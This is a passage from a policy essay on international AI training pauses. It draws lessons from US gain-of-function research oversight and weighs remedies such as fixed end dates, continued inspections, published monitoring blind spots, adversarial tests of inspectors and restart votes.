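The 2014 pause had already stopped the two projects that funding agencies referred to the panel in 2018, so in about seven years the agencies sent the panel only two other proposals. There may have been few to send, since researchers could have avoided work that would lead to a long review. But the agencies may have missed some, because HHS never defined when a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create a dangerous pathogen. The panel's advice was not binding, and the system mostly did not cover privately funded research.

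Critics think US controls on gain-of-function research missed an important case. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, says the US government kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause, and that the review panel never examined it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) concluded that the project met neither the criteria for the pause nor those for the later review. Two governments could similarly follow an AI pause in good faith and still disagree afterwards about whether a project had broken it, because they defined the banned work differently.

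In January 2023, GAO recommended that HHS define its standard and tell the public more about the panel. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS had done neither by December 2025.

This looks like complacency, since officials created a review system, rarely used it and left known faults in place, but other explanations fit too. The main agency responsible for sending projects to the panel also funded the research, so it had an interest in defining narrowly which projects needed review. Officials also did not neglect laboratory safety in general, since federal departments had carried out 49 of GAO's 58 recommendations on it over the previous decade. Nobody measured whether the pause had made officials feel safer, so the case shows that weak oversight can follow a pause, but not that confidence from the pause caused it.

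### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Trump ordered a new funding pause in May 2025, and NIH suspended projects under it in June. The White House completed a permanent policy in July 2026, and NIH notified researchers of it on 28 July in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment when they could seriously harm society, including making a pathogen easier to spread and recreating an extinct one. Wain-Hobson (2026) notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that this covers work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The funding ban therefore came 14 years after the first moratorium, which their experiments had prompted.

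A single independent body will review borderline projects, instead of a panel that relied on each agency to refer them. It may audit up to 25% of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous. Anyone who breaks the rules could lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A ban on privately funded work would need an act of Congress.

Scientists disagree about whether the policy will work. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks its vague wording could make it too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

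The history suggests that years of weak oversight can end in a sudden, broad ban. If complacency delayed work on AI verification until after a disaster, governments might impose a similarly sudden and broad halt, using untested definitions.

### Remedies and their costs

Setting goals before a pause, suggested earlier as a remedy for discredit, could also reduce complacency. Two governments could set precise goals and ask an outside group to judge whether they had met them, whereas the H5N1 researchers judged their own success against loose aims. *Mitigating pause failures*, by the campaign group PauseAI, similarly recommends stating beforehand when development should resume. It proposes resuming once developers can build provably safe AI, but that condition would turn a short pause into a long halt.

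If training cannot resume until the chip register is finished, the pause loses its fixed end date, which is what protects a short pause when monitoring is weak. A government could also delay the register on purpose to keep its rival from training. It would be safer to let training resume on schedule, even if the register is late, and publish which promises the governments had failed to keep.

Inspections that continue after the pause would guard against the belief that the danger is over. They would also help with a problem raised in *AI pause will likely backfire*, that stopping briefly and then removing every limit would make a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely. A critic in the comments agreed but said nobody was proposing this. A short pause with a fixed end would come close to it unless some limits stayed in place. However, governments would have to keep paying the inspectors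 and exposing their companies' secrets to them after their rivals were no longer paused. They should agree on this access before the pause begins, when each still wants the other to pause.

Publishing a list of what the monitoring could not have detected would do the most to reduce misplaced trust in it. For the six-month example in *Which of these tools need a pause to be built?*, the list would include unregistered clusters of fewer than 100 H100s, small secret research teams, and military sites that inspectors could not fully enter. The carbon tax experiments provide some evidence for this remedy, because telling people how little the cheap policy achieved helped restore support for the tax.

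Publishing a list of blind spots would help cheats. A rival government probably knows about most of them already, but companies and smaller countries may not. Governments could share the details privately and publish only a summary, such as the size of cluster that inspectors would probably miss, though it would have to be blunt enough for politicians to notice.

A government would learn much more about its monitoring from adversarial tests than from a clean record. The government in the earlier example is 50% sure that its monitoring is good (catching 90% of violations) and not poor (catching 30%). If testers secretly plant ten violations and inspectors find eight, the government can be more than 99% sure that its monitoring is good. Proving a high detection rate takes more tests. To show with 95% confidence that inspectors find at least 90% of violations, testers would have to plant 29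 and inspectors would have to find every one.

Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of violation the testers thought of. Planting test violations takes skilled staff and the cooperation of data centre owners. An inspector who found one might accuse the other country of cheating before anyone could explain. To prevent this, a few officials on both sides would need to know about each test in advance and keep it secret from the inspectors.

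Random checks would be cheaper because inspectors could audit only some of the sites that had reported nothing suspicious, as the new biology policy allows for research proposals. If officials audited the maximum of 25% every year, a researcher who filed one false declaration a year would have about a 68% chance of being audited within four years. That might deter a university, but it would be too slow to catch an AI breakout that could matter within months.

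The last remedy is to set a review date and keep training stopped until each government has examined the results and voted to restart. Leaders would then have to say what had become safer, instead of letting the pause expire. The current suspension of virus research is somewhat similar, because it continues until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the new review system.

That suspension also shows the downside of a pause. According to Huxiu, 40 projects that the government stopped in 2025 were still suspended in September 2026. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is unclear.

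For AI, a required vote would also make Barnett's permanent pause more likely. If one government quickly voted to resume development and the other could not agree, the second country would fall behind its rival. It might then refuse to join another pause, even if it thought the first had worked.

Governments could avoid complacency by letting training resume automatically and requiring a vote three months later on whether to continue, add limits or stop again. By then, inspectors would have seen how developers behaved after the restart. But the vote would come too late to prevent a rush in the first few weeks, so temporary limits on the largest training runs would have to last until it is held.
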